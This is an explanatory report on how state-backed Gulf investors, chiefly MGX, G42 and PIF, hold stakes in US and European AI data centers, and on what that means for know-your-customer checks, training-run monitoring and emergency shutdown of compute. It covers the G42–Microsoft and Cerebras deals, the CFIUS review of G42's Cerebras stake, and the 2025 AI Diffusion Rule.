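# Gulf state capital in Western AI data centers and what it means for oversight of computing power

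## Who owns an AI data center, who runs it, and what overseeing it would require

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of specialized chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest now cost tens of billions of dollars each. State-backed investors from the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait have supplied part of that money and have become part-owners of data centers in the United States and Europe and of some AI companies that use them. Some researchers and governments now see computing power, or "compute", as one of the few means by which an outside authority could monitor or halt AI development. Whether Gulf ownership interferes with such oversight depends on which part of a data center the investor owns and what rights came with the investment.

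Most of these investors are sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds owned by a state. MGX is the one built for AI. Abu Dhabi's government set it up in 2024 through Mubadala, one of the emirate's general-purpose funds, and G42, its AI and cloud group. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42. MGX also manages outside money, and in June 2026 it raised close to $50 billion from regional and global investors. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) is much older and invests in shares, bonds, property and funds that others manage. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, invests at home and abroad and owns Humain, the AI company it launched in May 2025. The Qatar Investment Authority invests the country's gas wealth. The Kuwait Investment Authority manages Kuwait's oil savings and,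 with origins in 1953, is usually considered the world's oldest sovereign fund.

These funds differ in how close they are to their governments. Morgan Lewis' *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026) notes that some sovereign funds act quite independently and only for profit, while others follow state strategy. A fund chaired by a national security adviser is hard to class as independent.

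### The layers of a data center

OpenAI owns neither the buildings nor the chips at its campus in Abilene, Texas. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile updated in November 2026 by the research organization Epoch AI, puts the site's computing load at 824 megawatts, its chips at the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 processors, and its capital cost at $31.2 billion.

The land and the grid connection are at the bottom, and a developer usually holds both. At Abilene, the energy company Lancium developed the campus, and others then built on it. The electric utility learns a fair amount about a site's size. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* of 2025 requires customers who ask for a very large connection, normally above 75 megawatts, to show that they own, lease or otherwise control the site, and to disclose their backup generators. These disclosures concern electricity and land, so the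 utility does not learn from them who rents the chips or for what purpose.

The utility can cut the power. The same law requires Texas utilities to prepare to curtail large loads connected after 2025 if the grid runs short of electricity, a provision nicknamed the "kill switch", according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. The provision does not cover danger from an AI model. A cut might not shut down the site either, since many campuses have generators. Epoch AI identified a power plant on the Abilene campus from satellite images.

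The next part is the building, with its power equipment and cooling. Its owner is the data center landlord. At Abilene the landlord is a joint venture, for which Crusoe (2025), the company building the site, announced $15 billion of funding together with funds managed by Blue Owl and the investment platform Primary Digital Infrastructure. Elsewhere the landlord may be a listed property company. According to Gravel2Gavel's *Investing in Data Centers*, the "hyperscalers" (giant cloud and internet companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft) own some campuses and lease others.

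How much a landlord sees depends on the lease. *Data Center Lease Considerations* (Bishop and Kuschel, 2026) describes several arrangements. Some landlords maintain everything except the tenant's own property, so their staff or contractors run the power and cooling from day to day. Others maintain the structure, building systems and common areas and leave the rented premises to the tenant. Some tenants take on nearly all the maintenance, partly to keep the landlord out once the building's shell is complete. A landlord who runs the power and cooling can presumably tell how heavily each hall is used and who enters it, even without a login to the computers. A landlord kept out by the lease may know little more than whether the rent has been paid.

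A landlord who runs a data center's power system can also turn it off, so landlords often have the physical means to stop a data center, but they seldom have a contractual right to do so. The cloud company CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to developers and leases most of its sites, says in its *2025 Annual Report* that "we do not control the operation of these third-party facilities". It lists among its risks for investors that the owners of those facilities might end contracts, stop services or shut a site down. According to *Data Centers* (2026), a leasing guide from the law firm Orrick, the industry standard is 99.999 percent availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year, and leases commonly make the landlord pay for falling short of agreed service levels. Bishop and Kuschel add that a landlord's right to terminate, even after the tenant defaults, is a major point of negotiation.

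Oracle owns the chips at Abilene. In 2025 the technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted a news report, based partly on unnamed sources, that Oracle would buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, install them at a site it had leased for 15 years, and lease the computing power to OpenAI. According to the same report, the site had received no money from Stargate, the venture that OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and MGX had announced in January 2025. A data center can therefore carry the name of a venture with a Gulf partner even if that partner owns none of it through the venture.

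The Abilene arrangement is common. Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The developer Vantage is building another site on the same plan twenty kilometers from the Abilene campus, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* again lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. Chips can also have several owners, through a joint venture or a "special purpose vehicle", a company that exists to hold one asset. Epoch AI found such joint ownership at some of the data centers of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. An investor in such a vehicle knows how many chips it owns and where they are, and can repossess them if the user stops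 paying, but would not normally have any part in running them.

The cluster operator, often the same company that owns the chips, runs them and sees more of what a customer is doing than anyone else outside the customer's company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what an operator can learn and do with the tools it already has. The operator knows who pays the bill and how much hardware the customer uses. From basic technical data, it can probably tell a large training run (the long computation that produces a model) from the everyday work of serving a finished model to users, and it can estimate how much computation either one used. It cannot tell what data went into the model, or whether the developer tested it for some dangerous ability, unless it looks at the customer's code and data. It can also revoke a customer's access altogether, which cloud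 companies do routinely.

The AI company at the top sees the code, the data, the purpose of the run and the test results, while everyone below it has only partial evidence. The company can also stop its own run or withdraw its own model at any time.

Heim and colleagues treat the "compute provider" as a firm that owns and operates data centers, and assign it the tasks of keeping records, checking customers and cutting off violators. That description fits Amazon or Google reasonably well on their own campuses. At Abilene, several companies share the role, and only Oracle is in a position to do most of these tasks. A Gulf fund that buys into the landlord is therefore investing in a company that can't do most of them.

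### What a state fund can buy, and the rights that come with it

A fund can invest in any of these layers, using several legal forms. For oversight, the fund's governance rights (board seats, vetoes and access to non-public information) matter more than the percentage it owns or its share of the profits. Investors negotiate these rights deal by deal and mostly in private, so this section can describe only the usual pattern.

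A limited partner is the most passive kind of investor. The fund commits money to a partnership, and a manager decides what to buy, when to sell and how to vote the shares. The limited partner receives financial reports and its share of the gains. Large limited partners often also get a seat on an advisory committee and the chance to invest alongside the partnership in a particular deal. Investing alongside it can bring rights that the partnership interest lacks. Some funds choose to stay passive. Morgan Lewis says sovereign funds may do so to limit the jurisdiction of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risk.

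A minority shareholder owns part of the company itself. A stake of a few percent may bring nothing beyond a vote. A larger one typically lets the shareholder appoint a director or board observer, receive regular operating reports, and veto a few decisions, such as selling the company or taking on heavy debt. These vetoes rarely affect daily operations, but a director may well hear about customers, planned sites and security failures.

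The largest shareholder can hold well under half the shares and still name more directors than anyone else. Whether this amounts to control depends on the other owners and on the shareholders' agreement. The price of a deal does not show who has control. For example, the $40 billion that a consortium including MGX agreed in October 2025 to pay for the landlord Aligned Data Centers did not determine who would appoint the board.

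A lender has no vote while the borrower pays. Its contract usually entitles it to financial information and lets it forbid some steps, such as further borrowing. If the borrower defaults, the lender can take the collateral, which may be the building or, as Epoch AI observes, the computing cluster. Tenants guard against this with "non-disturbance" clauses, which Bishop and Kuschel describe as protecting a tenant's lease when a lender forecloses on the landlord.

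The builder of a new site probably has the most influence, though much of it comes early. It chooses the location, negotiates the grid connection, hires the contractors and writes the first lease. It therefore has a say in whether the landlord or the tenant will run the power system, and in what the landlord's meters and cameras will record. Once a cloud company has taken over the premises, a builder that still owns the site may do little more than collect rent.

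Data center leases often forbid the landlord to sell the site, directly or indirectly, without the tenant's consent. Orrick also advises tenants to examine the upper tiers of the landlord's ownership, for commercial reasons, because an investor there might be a competitor or the landlord might lack the money to finish construction. Tenants don't have to use their right to refuse a sale for public purposes, but a large cloud company can sometimes block a change of ownership that a government would also oppose.

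### Why computing power is a point of control

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the general case for governing AI through its hardware. The nineteen researchers, some of them at OpenAI, compared compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and talent) and found it the easiest to govern, for four reasons.

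Frontier-scale AI, meaning work large enough to train or serve the most capable models of the day, is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in one place, with the buildings, cooling and power lines to match. By November 2026 Epoch AI was using satellite images and building permits to follow 96 large AI sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing load. But the images are poor evidence of ownership. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may remain unclear who owns the chips and who uses them, which an overseer would want to know about a site with foreign investors.

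Compute is also excludable, meaning that one party can keep another from using a chip, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to take back. It is quantifiable, since anyone with access can count chips and look up their speed, but no comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team. Few companies supply it. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data center graphics processors. Google and Amazon now also fill data centers with chips of their own design.

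Governments regulate most goods as finished products, but Sastry and colleagues argue against waiting that long with AI models, because a finished model is a file that thieves can steal. A copy runs on far less hardware than training required, and once copies have spread, no regulator can find every computer running them. During training, a dangerous model is still in one large, visible place.

The same researchers list problems with controls on compute. Better algorithms lower the amount of compute needed for a given ability, and some narrow models, such as those in biology, may be dangerous without using much of it. Controls also give developers a reason to evade them, can expose commercial secrets, and can hand a great deal of power to whoever operates them. The worry about small models matters little for the sites that Gulf funds are buying into, which are built for computing on the largest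 scale. The worries about secrets and power apply fully to those sites, and perhaps most of all to a state that is both investor and competitor.

### Three kinds of oversight

The first is checking customers. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a seller of computing power to establish who the customer is and who is behind it, much as banks must to prevent money laundering. Heim and colleagues thought this would probably be feasible if sellers focused on the few customers who rent at large scale. Resale complicates these checks, because a seller can know everything about its direct customer and still not know who is using its chips. Microsoft accounted for about 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and according to Epoch AI, Microsoft rents some of the capacity it obtains from smaller cloud companies to its own customers.

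Training-run monitoring covers any means by which an outside party learns that a large run is under way, how large it is and who is conducting it. The size is a matter of multiplication:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds

Epoch AI estimates that the whole Abilene campus can perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. A developer using a tenth of the campus for 90 days at 40 percent of its rated speed would perform roughly 6 × 10²⁶ operations, about six times the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked. The cluster's operator would know every number in that calculation, while a landlord could at best infer them indirectly from electricity use. Even the operator can miss a run that a developer has divided among several clouds, so Heim and colleagues want providers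 to report in a common format.

An emergency shutdown means quickly stopping a training run, a running model or a whole site because of danger. The AI company can stop its own run or model. The cluster operator can cut off an account, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that it could not single out and stop one particular model, at least without seeing the customer's code or data. The landlord and the utility can only cut the power, which also stops every other job in the building and does not affect copies of the model elsewhere.

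To oversee a data center, a government needs a company it can give orders to. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main legal grounds for such orders. A state has authority over what happens on its territory, and over its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. In the paper's sample of 775 data center projects outside the United States, American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the total by investment value, which gives the US government some legal authority over sites outside its territory. The sample excludes American sites because they are plainly under US jurisdiction already, and an Emirati shareholder does not change that. In Europe, the host country and the operator's home country may both have a claim to jurisdiction. The investor's home state also has a claim over its own fund,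 but an order from Abu Dhabi to an Abu Dhabi fund can affect a data center only as far as the fund's own rights allow.

### An illustration: from a state fund to an AI company

In a hypothetical example, a state fund supplies 30 percent of the money in an investment partnership, as a limited partner. The partnership buys half of a company that owns a building in Ohio. That company leases the building to a cloud company, which installs its own chips and rents them to an AI company to train a model.

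The fund has a 15 percent economic interest in the building (0.30 × 0.50) and none in the chips. A regulator that wanted to know who was training the model would go to the cloud company, because the landlord might know only the cloud company's name and the fund might not know even that. The cloud company or the AI company could stop the run in an orderly way. The landlord could stop it by cutting the power, but would most likely breach its lease.

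Now suppose the fund also negotiates a seat on the landlord's board. Its stake is still 15 percent, but its director can now read reports on the building's power use and security, and vote on whether the landlord should install a remote cut-off. The cloud company still owns the chips, and nobody from the fund or the landlord has a login to them.

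## Up to 2024: Gulf money meets its first security conditions

Gulf states invested heavily in technology companies years before they bought into AI data centers. Their largest channel was SoftBank's Vision Fund, launched in 2017. PIF committed $45 billion and Mubadala $15 billion, together about 60 percent of a fund that grew to nearly $100 billion. Both were limited partners, so SoftBank chose the investments. These included Uber, WeWork and almost 5 percent of Nvidia, a stake SoftBank sold in 2019, before the AI boom.

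A limited partner with that much money in a fund has some influence over it. In January 2019 SoftBank cut a planned investment in the office company WeWork from $16 billion to $2 billion, and press reports attributed the cut partly to commercial objections from the two Gulf funds. G42 was the first Gulf technology investor to cause serious alarm in Washington over AI, and that alarm was about China.

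### G42's Chinese suppliers and partners

G42 had worked openly with Chinese companies since its early years. It used Huawei equipment, and during the pandemic it set up a testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi with the Chinese genetics company BGI. In November 2023, newspapers citing unnamed officials reported that US intelligence agencies feared American technology could reach Chinese companies or the Chinese state through G42.

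Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made the public accusation in the committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024). The letter asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to the Entity List. American suppliers need a license to sell controlled goods to the foreign organizations on that list. According to Space War, the letter alleged that G42 "maintains active relationships with blacklisted entities including Huawei and Beijing Genomics Institute". It also alleged that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, ran or was affiliated with a network of Emirati and Chinese companies whose work supported the Chinese military and human rights abuses.

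G42 rejected the allegations. Its dealings with Huawei and BGI were already public, so the dispute was over the network and its military connections. On those points, the public has only G42's denial and Gallagher's description of documents the committee had reviewed. The Commerce Department did not put G42 on the list.

Before the letter, in late 2023, G42 had announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms, selling its Chinese investments and moving to non-Chinese technology, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. Xiao told the *Financial Times* that December that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

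G42 sold its Chinese shares before it dealt with its Chinese hardware. Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) reported that Gallagher welcomed news of the sale in February 2024, while G42 did not immediately comment. Press reports said that at least some of the portfolio had passed to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun. If so, G42 had met the literal terms of its promise, but the holdings had stayed within the sheikh's network. The removal of Huawei equipment is harder for outsiders to verify, because a share sale usually leaves a record, while only someone with access to G42's buildings could confirm that the equipment was gone.

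### Condor Galaxy: a Gulf-owned supercomputer in California

While US policymakers argued over G42's access to American chips, G42 was acquiring AI supercomputers in the United States. Cerebras, a California company that makes AI chips the size of dinner plates, announced the first in July 2023 as part of a planned network called Condor Galaxy. The first two machines were in Santa Clara and Stockton, California. The third, announced in March 2024, was in Dallas, Texas.

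Cerebras' *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), a draft prospectus, refers to "the Condor Galaxy Cloud owned by Group 42 Holding Ltd" (G42). G42 began by renting cloud computing from Cerebras in the second quarter of 2023. In the third quarter it ordered a supercomputer made of 64 Cerebras systems, along with a multi-year contract for data center space and operating services. It ordered two more supercomputers in the fourth quarter. G42 paid Cerebras $65.1 million in 2023, 83 percent of the chipmaker's revenue.

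The machines were modest by today's standards. Cerebras rates its third-generation system at 0.125 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second), so the Dallas machine, with 64 of them, comes to 8 exaFLOPS. The two California machines each had 64 previous-generation systems, which were half as fast, for 4 exaFLOPS each. The total of 16 exaFLOPS is less than 1 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for the Abilene campus, though Cerebras and Epoch AI may count operations differently.

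G42 had a stronger legal position here than a fund that buys shares in a data center landlord, because it owned the chips and, as the cloud provider, chose the customers. But Cerebras, an American company, operated the hardware. G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), in Abu Dhabi, used the first machine to train Jais, a language model for Arabic and English.

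No public document shows that the US government attached an oversight condition to any of this, and the main rules of the time would have missed it:

- Export licensing covers goods that leave the country, and these machines stayed in it.
- CFIUS reviews purchases of companies and certain real estate. G42 was buying computers.
- The October 2023 executive order on AI asked for reports on computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second and, for most models, on training runs above 10²⁶ operations in total. The largest Condor Galaxy machine reached 8 percent of the first figure. All three working together for 90 days, at 40 percent of their rated speed, would have performed about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half of the second.
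- No federal rule then in force required a cloud company to find out who its customers were.

When Cerebras announced the first machine, it promised to operate the system under US law so that adversary states could not use it. US courts can easily enforce orders against an American operator in an American building, and Cerebras staff could presumably have stopped a run on request. But Cerebras depended on G42 for most of its income, which made it awkward for the company to police G42's customers.

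### Chip licenses become a bargaining tool

The US introduced controls on AI chips in October 2022, initially aimed at China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licensing requirement to several groups of countries, partly out of concern that chips were reaching China through third countries. One of those groups, Country Group D:4, includes the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, so American companies then needed a license to ship advanced AI chips to any of the four.

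According to Cerebras, the rule also covered exports to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Country Group D:5, which includes China, wherever the chips were going. It had no such provision for Gulf companies, so an Emirati company could put chips in a country outside the listed groups without meeting the new requirement, and putting them in the United States involved no export.

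The power this gave Washington came largely from how licensing works. Cerebras warned its investors that BIS might refuse a license, fail to decide in time, or attach conditions the buyer could not accept, and that BIS could change the rules at any time. For a Gulf government planning a national AI industry, a long delay was nearly as bad as a refusal, because the data center would stand empty in the meantime. Gulf buyers also had no good alternative supplier. Nvidia and its main rivals were all American, and buying more from China's Huawei would have made the next U.S. license harder to get.

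A licensing officer can also ask for concessions that have little to do with the shipment, such as the removal of Chinese equipment from another building. BIS could not use the rule directly against a Gulf fund buying part of an American data center, because nothing crosses a border. But a state that wants to import chips has good reason to avoid trouble over its investments in the United States.

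### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Microsoft and G42 announced their partnership in mid-April 2024. Unlike in most deals in this history, the money went from an American company to an Emirati one.

Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, which let Microsoft see some of what a cloud operator can see of G42's activity. The two companies also signed a security agreement. Microsoft (2024) described it as the first binding agreement of its kind and said the companies had developed it "in close consultation with both the UAE and U.S. governments".

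The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement has a misleading title, because its parties are Microsoft and G42. The US and UAE governments helped to shape it and received assurances, but Microsoft describes it as a contract between companies. If G42 broke it, Microsoft would be the obvious party to take action, and Microsoft had $1.5 billion invested in G42 and a growing business in the Emirates. It later put its total spending in the UAE from 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion.

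Neither company has published the agreement. What is known of its terms comes from the companies' own summaries and from press interviews:

| Subject | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The companies promised to follow "world-class best practices" and to obey US and international trade and security law | The technical standards, who inspects, and what either government is told |
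| Customers | Executives told reporters that the agreement included know-your-customer checks | Which customers are barred, how far the checks go, and whether they cover resale |
| Chinese equipment | Press reports said G42 had agreed to strip it from its operations | A deadline, an inventory, or any independent confirmation |
| Enforcement | Smith told reporters that Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration in London | The penalties, and whether the US government can force Microsoft to act |

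The board seat also provided some oversight. Middle East AI News argued that having Smith, Microsoft's most senior legal figure, on the board gave some assurance that G42 was staying within American limits on China. He would have been well placed to notice a new deal with Huawei. But directors normally owe loyalty to the company they direct, so Smith could not simply report to Washington. A Gulf fund's director on the board of an American data center company would likewise be well placed to notice its deals, but would normally owe loyalty to that company rather than to Gulf interests.

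After the deal, two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Michael McCaul, asked the National Intelligence Council for a formal assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese military, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They evidently did not think the private contract had settled the matter, even though officials had taken part in the negotiations. The government's strongest hold on G42 was export licensing, which was separate from the contract. Microsoft still needed licenses to bring advanced chips to the Emirates, and the Commerce Department could set its own conditions when it granted them.

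### The review of G42's stake in Cerebras

A G42 affiliate bought roughly 1 percent of Cerebras for about $40 million in November 2021. In May 2024, a month after the Microsoft announcement, G42 agreed to buy about 22.9 million more shares at $14.66 each, for $335 million. These were preferred shares that would turn into ordinary voting shares when Cerebras listed on the stock market.

Cerebras also gave G42 an option to increase its holding if it bought enough computers. If G42 placed a single order of more than $500 million, it could spend up to a tenth of the order's value on further shares at 17.5 percent below the market price. An order of $1 billion would have let it pay $100 million for shares worth about $121 million. Both the purchase and the option depended on regulatory approval.

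G42's purchase of voting shares in Cerebras led to the review. G42 was close to a foreign government and had a disputed history in China, while Cerebras was an American designer of advanced AI chips whose customers included national laboratories. The companies notified CFIUS voluntarily. NBC Miami reported that they then changed the agreement to give G42 non-voting shares and withdrew the notice. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), they argued that CFIUS had no authority to review purchases of non-voting shares. However, the law also considers whether an investor gains influence through board rights or access to technical information.

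Even after the notice was withdrawn, the review was still holding up Cerebras' stock market listing in late March 2025. SiliconANGLE mentioned concern that federal staff cuts were slowing approval of sensitive transactions. Cerebras announced on March 31 that CFIUS had cleared the sale, more than ten months after the companies signed the deal and about two weeks before G42's deadline to complete the purchase. If CFIUS attached conditions, they are not public.

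G42 appears not to have bought the shares. According to Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share agreement was amended in August 2025 and by then covered only $85 million of shares, all of which other investors had bought in 2024. Cerebras also booked a $363.3 million gain in the second quarter of 2025, when a contract whose value depended on a future transaction came to an end. The timing fits the lapse of G42's purchase, although Cerebras may have had other such contracts.

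Alpha Wave Ventures II, already a shareholder, agreed in May 2024 to buy shares in the same sale as G42 and completed its $45 million purchase that September. According to press reports from 2022, the investment firm Alpha Wave launched the fund with Chimera, an Abu Dhabi investment company in Sheikh Tahnoun's business group. Some Emirati money may therefore have been invested indirectly through the fund, whether or not G42 completed its purchase.

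#### What the delay cost

Cerebras submitted its first draft prospectus in June 2024 and listed its shares in May 2026. The CFIUS review explains only part of the delay, since more than a year passed between clearance and listing. The company's dependence on one customer was also a problem for investors. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Seeks to Raise $3.5 Billion in US IPO* (2026) reported that Cerebras raised $1.1 billion privately in the autumn of 2025 and withdrew its registration, then filed again confidentially in early 2026.

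The company benefited from the wait. It sold its shares at $185 each and raised more than $5.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras' May IPO Raised More Than $5.5 Billion at $185 a Share* (2026). G42 did less well, since the stake it had agreed to buy for $335 million would have been worth about $4.2 billion at that price.

#### Off the investor list, but not gone

In December 2025, ahead of Cerebras' new attempt to go public, G42 no longer appeared on the company's list of investors, as Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) noted. But that same month, Cerebras gave G42 a warrant (a right to buy shares at a fixed price) for about 1.86 million non-voting shares at one cent each. It issued a second warrant, for about 1.66 million shares, in April 2026. G42 used both in full, according to Cerebras.

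The two warrants gave G42 about 3.5 million shares, roughly 1.6 percent of the company, worth some $650 million at the listing price. The shares carry no votes but can convert into shares that do. Even after conversion, G42 would have less than 0.1 percent of the votes, because the founders and early investors hold shares with 20 votes each.

G42 had far more influence over Cerebras as a customer than as a shareholder. It accounted for 85 percent of Cerebras' revenue in 2024. In 2025 its share fell to 24 percent, but MBZUAI, which Cerebras treats as a related party of G42 for accounting purposes, accounted for another 62 percent. In 2024 G42 also paid $300 million in advance, which Cerebras could spend only on manufacturing. If the orders never came, Cerebras would have to return any unspent money and hand over its rights to the inventory it had bought with the rest. Reviewers who concentrate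 on shareholdings can miss this kind of dependence. OpenAI, which became a major Cerebras customer in December 2025, went further and obtained a clause that restricts Cerebras' sales to some of OpenAI's named competitors.

### One bargain at a time

Between 2023 and early 2025, the same Emirati company faced very different terms from one deal to the next. It could own supercomputers in California and choose who used them, with no known government conditions. To buy a minority stake in the company that built those computers, it had to give up voting rights and wait most of a year. To get Microsoft's investment and technology, it made commitments about customers and Chinese equipment that went well beyond the deal.

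The outcome depended on whether a transaction happened to need an official's permission. Officials could ask for a great deal when it did, but had little leverage otherwise. The level of danger does not explain the difference very well. A cloud owner can decide who trains a model, which a small shareholder in a chipmaker cannot do.

Negotiating case by case let officials press G42 on Huawei, their specific concern, without imposing the same terms on a Kuwaiti pension investor. It also let them bargain, and G42 gave up Chinese suppliers because it wanted American ones more. But the terms stayed mostly secret, so other governments could not copy them and outsiders could not check whether G42 was keeping them. The terms also bound no one else, so a different Gulf fund or American partner would require new negotiations. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration tried to replace these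 separate bargains on chip exports with general rules through its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that May and went back to negotiating.

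## 2025: advanced chips offered in return for investment in the United States

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published a general rule for selling AI chips abroad. The rule was meant to keep giant data center campuses within the United States and its close allies. Companies were to start complying on May 15, 2025, but Trump administration officials stopped enforcing the rule on May 13. On May 15, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi to unveil a campus of this kind.

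### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement for some. Companies based in any of eighteen partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips there largely without a license. The bureau would normally refuse licenses for China, Macau and the other destinations under the strictest controls. All four Gulf states were in the large middle group, for which the framework limited the amount each country could buy.

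BIS measured the limits in "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limits convert into H100s as follows:

| Route open to a Gulf buyer | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no license | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
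| Ordinary licenses | 790 million for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licenses, if the government gave security assurances | Up to twice that | 100,000 |
| "National validated end user" status | 633 million per company in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted in advance. A Gulf company such as G42 could apply for this status and, if approved, its chips would not count against the national limit. BIS set the company limits so that the largest permitted cluster would be about a year behind what the most advanced models needed.

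American cloud companies could apply for a broader status that let them build in most of the world. They had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent of it in any one country outside the partner group. Microsoft could therefore have expanded in the Emirates, but only in proportion to what it built elsewhere.

Vetted companies also had to follow security guidelines, which BIS published as a supplement to the export regulations. Different companies may own a data center, guard it, own its chips and run them, so the rule specified that the owner of the chips had to apply. If another company ran the chips, that company needed its own authorization. The applicant also had to name any other companies whose cooperation it needed to meet the requirements, and disclose its dealings with government and military organizations in China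 and the other restricted destinations.

The new rule mostly closed the gap that had let Emirati companies put chips in countries outside the 2023 controls without a license, because the exemption for partner countries did not cover companies with a parent based elsewhere. An Emirati-owned company in France would have needed a license for all but small orders, though BIS would have presumed in favor of granting it. French buyers using the exemption had to certify that, without permission, they would not rent to companies from outside the partner group enough computing power to train the most advanced closed models. A minority Gulf stake in a French data center company would presumably not have affected its eligibility for the exemption, since its ultimate parent would have stayed the same.

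Chipmakers and many of the countries limited by the rule objected strongly to it. Nvidia and AMD argued that it could push buyers toward China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and a G42 director, told the Senate that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI.

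On May 13, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rescission of the Biden-era AI diffusion rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The bureau promised a replacement.

BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule but did not repeal it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) and found that the Commerce Department had not taken the steps needed for repeal and that the rule was still legally in effect. In principle, officials could have started enforcing it again without writing a new one.

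The 2023 licensing requirement still applied to the Gulf, so American companies needed permission for each large sale. But no enforced rule now limited how many chips a country could have or specified what a buyer had to do to get more, so both were open to negotiation.

### The May 2025 agreements

The Emirati agreement, called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, centers on a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, about six times the computing load of OpenAI's campus in Abilene. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus will cover ten square miles and draw on nuclear, solar and gas power. G42 is to build it, and American companies are to help operate it. The computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the two governments promised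 to cooperate on know-your-customer checks for access.

A week later, OpenAI was named as the campus's first tenant. Its announcement, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, described a 1-gigawatt cluster there, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. OpenAI's partners on the project were G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The announcement also included a promise of Emirati investment in OpenAI's Stargate data centers in the United States, a venture in which MGX was already a partner.

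The governments did not publish the number of chips. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* cited unnamed sources for a figure of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A later Bloomberg story, carried by The Star as *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), gave the same figure, also from unnamed sources. A fifth of the chips would go to G42. American officials had earlier considered about 100,000 a year for the whole UAE, and some thought the United States had received too little for the increase, particularly on China.

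The Saudi arrangements were looser. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Trump's visit to the kingdom announced $600 billion of Saudi investment in the United States, including plans by the Saudi company DataVolt to invest $20 billion in American AI data centers and energy infrastructure. It did not require Saudi Arabia to match its own data centers with American ones.

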